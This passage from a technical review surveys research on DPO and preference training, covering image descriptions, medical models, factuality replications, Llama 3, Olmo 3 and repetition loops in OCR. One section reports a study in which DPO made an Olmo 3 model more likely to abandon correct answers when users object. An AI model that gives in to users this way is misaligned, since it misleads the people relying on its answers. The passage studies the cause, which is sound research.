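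In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more precise credit prevents this loss of content in image descriptions. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B with reinforcement learning on its own descriptions and checked which of 160 kinds of object were in each image. When each description received a single reward based on its rate of false objects, that rate dropped to 4%, but the model also mentioned far fewer of the real objects. When the single reward also covered completeness, the model mentioned more real objects, but the rate of false ones rose to 17%.

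Their own method, SCAPO, rewards each part of a sentence separately. It penalises a part that mentions a false object, rewards one that mentions a new real object, and slightly penalises one that mentions no object. The rate of false objects fell from 11.8% to 9.4%, and the share of real objects mentioned rose from 50.5% to 69.6%. Rewarding smaller units was not always better, because training became unstable and false objects increased when Long and colleagues gave each object a separate reward.

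Ordinary DPO had a milder form of the problem. The caption score in the table is the harmonic mean of the share of mentioned objects that are in the image and the share of objects in the image that the model mentions. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, here gave one reward to each description.

| Training | AMBER | COCO, original labels | COCO, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
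| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

DPO was the only method besides SCAPO that improved all three description scores, but its accuracy on AMBER's questions about what is in an image fell from 83.9% to 71.8%. SCAPO's lead over DPO doesn't isolate the effect of finer credit, because the two methods used different labels and different kinds of training, and the new COCO labels use the same list of objects that SCAPO trained on.

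### Repeat tests on other models

Later tests by other teams have given mixed results for training only on the marked words. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO and Mask-DPO on two models that interpret medical images. It describes Mask-DPO as rewarding only the tokens that differ between the two responses, so its masks may not match the sentence masks of the original method. SLAKE and VQA-RAD are sets of questions about medical images, and the last row scores written reports on chest X-rays.

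| Test | HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B, DPO | HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B, Mask-DPO | Qwen3-VL 4B, DPO | Qwen3-VL 4B, Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE, closed questions | 79.4 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| SLAKE, open questions | 55.4 | 57.1 | 50.8 | 59.5 |
| VQA-RAD, closed questions | 71.7 | 73.2 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| VQA-RAD, open questions | 39.5 | 43.7 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Chest X-ray reports | 71.7 | 58.4 | 71.1 | 75.1 |

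Mask-DPO did better in eight of the ten comparisons, but HuatuoGPT-Vision's reports became much worse, probably because a loss restricted to a few tokens does not keep the rest of the text close to the reference model. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues' own method, FIRE-MPO, also rewards only the differing words, but adds a KL penalty at every token. Removing that penalty lowered its report score by 22.28 points. Subtracting this from its score of 80.70 with HuatuoGPT-Vision gives 58.42, the same as the Mask-DPO result.

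The same team observed under-correction directly. Medical datasets often use an expert's reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The experts' answers tend to be shorter and more structured. When the team trained a model on such pairs with DPO, it copied the length of the references, but its medical accuracy didn't improve. Its implicit reward ranked more pairs correctly because style alone was enough to tell the two responses apart. FIRE-MPO avoids this difference in style by editing only the medically wrong or decisive words in the model's own answers.

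To see where training had changed the probabilities, the researchers also compared the log-ratios that three trained models gave to medical terms in the same correct X-ray reports. DPO gave these terms the highest log-ratio in 14% of reports and FIRE-MPO in 59%. FIRE-MPO's high figure is unsurprising because it trains on just those terms, but the DPO figure fits the other evidence that much of DPO's margin comes from other words.

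The results that cast the most doubt on these methods come from Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. They tried to reproduce the published results of five training methods for factual accuracy, and none held up in full. FLAME, one of two methods that learn from fixed datasets of labelled answers, uses DPO and ranks whole answers by their share of correct claims. They reproduced its improvement on biographies but could not confirm that it preserves helpfulness, because its win rate on AlpacaEval was 37.7%, compared with the published 51.2%.

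The other, FactAlign, adds a label for every sentence and trains with a form of KTO. The original paper reported a gain of 24.8 points on a score that combines accuracy and detail. When Amatya and colleagues ran the training themselves, the score fell by 2.6 points, although the model released by FactAlign's developers beat its starting point by 2.7. The new run left out general-purpose training data, and the original paper had also found no gain without that data, so the sentence labels were not enough by themselves.

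Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ran the same four tests on each resulting model. The only significant improvements over the original model were two results on long answers. The researchers trained small sets of added parameters instead of the whole model, which may have limited the gains, and they didn't include Mask-DPO. The results are a reason for caution about factuality gains that only one team has measured, but they don't show that sentence labels are useless.

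Some of the uncertainty comes from the tests. Common factuality scores give credit for any claim that has supporting evidence, even if it doesn't answer the question. FactGRPO, one of the five methods, also rewarded such claims during training, and 36% of its biographies contained irrelevant claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of correct claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers. Changing the evidence source, the number of facts expected in a full answer or the judge affected the scores more than any training method did.

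## How model developers use DPO and adjust it

Developers' technical reports describe training at full scale and record faults that small experiments may miss. But developers usually change the data, the loss and the training stages before and after DPO at the same time, so their reports rarely show which change produced a result.

### Llama 3 and the end of a response

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained models of up to 405 billion parameters. In each of six post-training rounds, Meta collected new comparisons, used a reward model to pick responses for SFT, and then ran DPO on the latest pairs with β = 0.1. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

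Llama 3 uses special tokens to mark each message's source, destination and end. When these tokens counted towards the DPO loss, the model could repeat the end of its answer or stop abruptly. Meta suspects this happened because the tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so the loss pushed their probability up and down at once. It therefore left them out of the loss for both responses.

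The end marker was probably the main problem. A header that opens both responses cancels like any other shared prefix, but the end marker doesn't, because it follows different text in each response. Suppose the marker has a probability of 0.95 where the chosen response ends and 0.60 where the rejected one ends. DPO pushes the marker's score up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, each in proportion to one minus its probability, which gives 0.05 up and 0.40 down. If much of each push carries over to the other context, the model becomes less likely to stop and may start repeating itself. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would become more likely to stop too soon.

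A loss on whole responses can produce this kind of local failure. The annotator's choice probably had nothing to do with the marker, but DPO gives it the same weight as the words that decided the choice, and one error at that token spoils an otherwise good answer. Meta offers its explanation as a hypothesis and reports no comparison with and without the mask. But the explanation fits the earlier measurement by Liu and colleagues, in which the end marker lost more probability than any other common token.

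Meta also added an SFT loss on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve their format and prevent likelihood displacement. Its strength depends on whether training sums or averages the loss over tokens. If summed, it would push each chosen token four times as hard as DPO does at the start of training (0.2 against 0.05). If averaged over 284 tokens, the mean response length in Meta's preference data, its strength would be only 0.0007, which is weaker than DPO's push until the reward margin reaches about 5.

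An SFT loss also trains the model to reproduce any mistakes in the chosen response. Meta's annotators could reduce this risk by editing the response they preferred, and the edited version then ranked above both originals. For tool use, they compared single messages instead of whole dialogues, so each label refers to less text. However, Meta discarded pairs with similar responses, which may have removed some of the near-identical pairs that best isolate a small error.

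### Masking common words

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, apply a similar mask to ordinary words. They count the tokens in 4,000 training pairs and exclude from the reward margin any token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the total. The model still receives these tokens as context. One mask covers 50 types, including "the", "of", "or", commas and line breaks.

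In a test of whether common tokens carry little information about preferences, a fixed reward model scored full and edited responses from Anthropic's dialogue data. It matched the human labels 67.8% of the time on full responses, 61.4% without the common tokens and 51.7% on the common tokens alone. Deleting the same number of tokens at random gave 56.7%.

With Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the mask raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.7% to 52.8%, and on Arena-Hard from 52.1% to 53.4%. These gains support Meta's suspicion about shared tokens. But because the list is fixed, the mask removes common words even when they matter. If a contract requires two conditions and the model writes "or" where it should write "and", the mask removes both words from the loss, so the pair no longer corrects the error directly.

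### Strong and weak writers in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a Think model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct model, which doesn't. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each response, for example by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running code against tests.

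For Olmo 3 Think, the developers used Qwen 3 32B's responses to 200,000 prompts as the chosen ones and Qwen 3 0.6B's as the rejected ones, so nobody had to judge individual pairs. They filtered only the chosen responses, because a faulty rejected response may still provide a useful contrast. They trained for one pass over the data and tested several learning rates and dataset sizes, because DPO worked best when training stopped early.

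They turned to DPO because SFT had stopped helping. On a development version of the 7B model, more SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average over ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the preference pairs raised it to 72.9. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, show the same contrast on school mathematics. A model that scored 76.0% fell to 46.4% after SFT on weak data, but rose to 81.5% when trained with DPO instead.

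The developers also compared the training stages on the 7B model, using 1,000 steps of RLVR in the runs that included it. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition.

| Training | Average of ten tests | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 75.1 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT and RLVR | 71.9 | 70.7 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
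| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 | 73.4 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

Adding DPO before RLVR raised the average by 2.2 points. DPO lowered the IFEval score by 2.0 points, and RLVR then raised it by more than that, though the RLVR prompts used some of the same kinds of constraint as IFEval. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise. The comparison is still unusually informative for a developer's report because it adds or removes whole stages, but it doesn't test whether another preference loss would have worked as well.

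The strong-and-weak recipe may not suit every model. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B raised the average score of Qwen2 1.5B Instruct by only 0.2 points, while a mixed preference set made for OLMo 2 1B raised it by 3.2. Olmo 3 Instruct uses both approaches. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that its mix contains 125,000 strong-and-weak pairs, 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations.

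### A fault that no pair displays

Blank and colleagues found that DPO made Olmo 3 7B Instruct more likely to abandon a correct answer. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same through RLVR.

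Direct examples can't explain the increase, because only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs contain a factual correction by the user, and the model doesn't give up a correct answer in any of them. The cause appears to be which models wrote the responses. Qwen 3 32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B. Training only on the strong-and-weak pairs produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%.

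The mathematics of DPO shows why the writers matter. Suppose one model, $C$, writes every chosen response and another, $R$, writes every rejected one. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ in a pair, the probability that $y$ is the chosen one is

$$\frac{p_C(y)\,p_R(y')}{p_C(y)\,p_R(y') + p_C(y')\,p_R(y)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)} - \log\frac{p_C(y')}{p_R(y')}\right)$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a response. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of $\log(p_C/p_R)$, so DPO rewards anything that $C$ writes more often than $R$, whether or not it makes the response better.

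Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models on pairs from different writers. The log ratio of the two writers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Six other preference losses, including IPO and SimPO, had at least as strong an effect as DPO, while SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half the increase. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs barely helped.

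Tülu 3 8B, another model from the Allen Institute, became slightly less likely to give in during its original DPO stage, which used judged responses from a varied pool. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B, the model gave in more than twice as often as it had after SFT. This is much stronger evidence than a developer's report alone, because the experiment kept the same prompts and changed which models wrote the responses.

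The result also helps explain under-correction. A loss that adds up small differences over whole responses can pass on a trait spread thinly across a dataset, even if no single pair displays it. A wrong date in a few rejected responses provides a much weaker signal.

### DPO beside reinforcement learning

The developers of several open models from 2024 and 2025 included a DPO stage in training but built their preference pairs differently. The table draws on the developers' reports, Blank and colleagues, and Lambert's course lecture on DPO (*Lecture 6*).

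| Model | Preference pairs | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Human comparisons of two models' responses | DPO with masked formatting tokens and an SFT loss |
| Tülu 3 | Judged responses from a pool that includes the model itself | DPO |
| SmolLM 3 | Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | DPO on reasoning |
| Olmo 3 Think | Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | DPO on reasoning |
| LFM2 (Liquid AI) | Partly fresh responses | DPO with log-ratios adjusted for length |
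| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | Responses scored by a reward model | DPO combined with a loss that classifies single responses |

Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and LFM2 all use DPO followed by RLVR. But according to *Olmo 3*, most recent open efforts to build reasoning models have left out preference training, with SmolLM 3 as one exception. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, thinks DPO is most useful in recipes that combine training data from many different models. He calls it "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model", because he thinks most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can produce better models.

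RLVR locates errors within a response no more precisely than DPO does. In Olmo 3's version, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and every token of a response gets the same credit, which is the response's reward minus the group's average. The advantage is that the responses come from the current model, so if it keeps making a mistake that the program can detect, new failures keep appearing in the training data. The weight on a fixed DPO pair, by contrast, fades once its margin is large. But when every response in a group fails, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

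### Repetition loops in a text-recognition model

DPO was more successful against a fault that fills most of a response. Dharma-AI trains models to transcribe scanned pages in Brazilian Portuguese, and these models sometimes repeat a word or phrase until they reach the output limit. In *Direct Preference Optimization Beyond Chatbots*, published on Hugging Face in June 2026, the company described its solution, which was to keep failed transcriptions and use them as rejected responses.

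In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used four models, after SFT, to transcribe each of 23,726 pages. A larger model scored these transcriptions and the reference transcription for completeness, accuracy and format. From 237,260 possible pairs, the team kept 49,170, choosing pairs with a loop as the rejected response wherever possible. They then trained five models with the ordinary DPO loss and tested them on 496 other pages. The quality score, from 0 to 1, measures similarity to the correct text.

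| Model | Pages with loops, SFT | Pages with loops, DPO | Quality, SFT | Quality, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR 2 7B | 5 | 2 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Nanonets OCR2 3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80 | 20 | 0.640 | 0.654 |

The company's headline figures are an average reduction of 59.4% and a best case of 87.6%, but the best case is a fall from eight pages to one. Gemma's fall from 80 pages to 20 is firmer evidence. (A second table in the paper lists three pages for olmOCR after DPO instead of two.) The blog post also says that the reduction did not lower transcription quality, which isn't true of Qwen2.5-VL 3B.

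The rejected examples came from a pool shared by the four models, so at least one of the five trained models learned only from other models' failures, although the post presents the examples as the model's own. The experiments also didn't test DPO without the loops or a longer SFT stage, and the post acknowledges that the results can't establish the cause.

The success is still plausible, because a label on the whole response is well suited to correcting loops. Suppose a rejected transcription repeats itself for 7,000 tokens, each with a probability close to 1. If training lowers the log-probability of each token by only 0.003, the total falls by 21 nats, which adds 2.1 to the margin at β = 0.1. A change that small would barely change the probability of a wrong date. But a model that samples its output can leave a loop at any token, so it would now do so after about 330 tokens on average.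 A model that always picks the most probable token would leave only if another token overtook the repeated one. DPO lowers the loop's total log-probability, which determines how likely the loop is to continue to the limit.

Training a model only at the point where a loop starts can also reduce loops. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that finds the first token of the first repetition and trains the model to prefer up to 20 alternatives at that position. This reduced the share of responses with loops from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of LFM2.5 2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5 4B. Training for too long tended to damage the models and often created new loops. Liquid AI did not compare the method with ordinary DPO, and it tested on reasoning problems instead of scanned pages, so the two sets of results don't show which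 approach is better.

DPO left a smaller fault in the DharmaOCR models, which tend to copy text from a page's header, footer or margin into the main-text field, even though the judge had scored the training transcriptions for accuracy and format. Cardoso and colleagues now remove more than 80% of these copies with a program that looks for exact matches, and they plan to train against the rest with RLVR.
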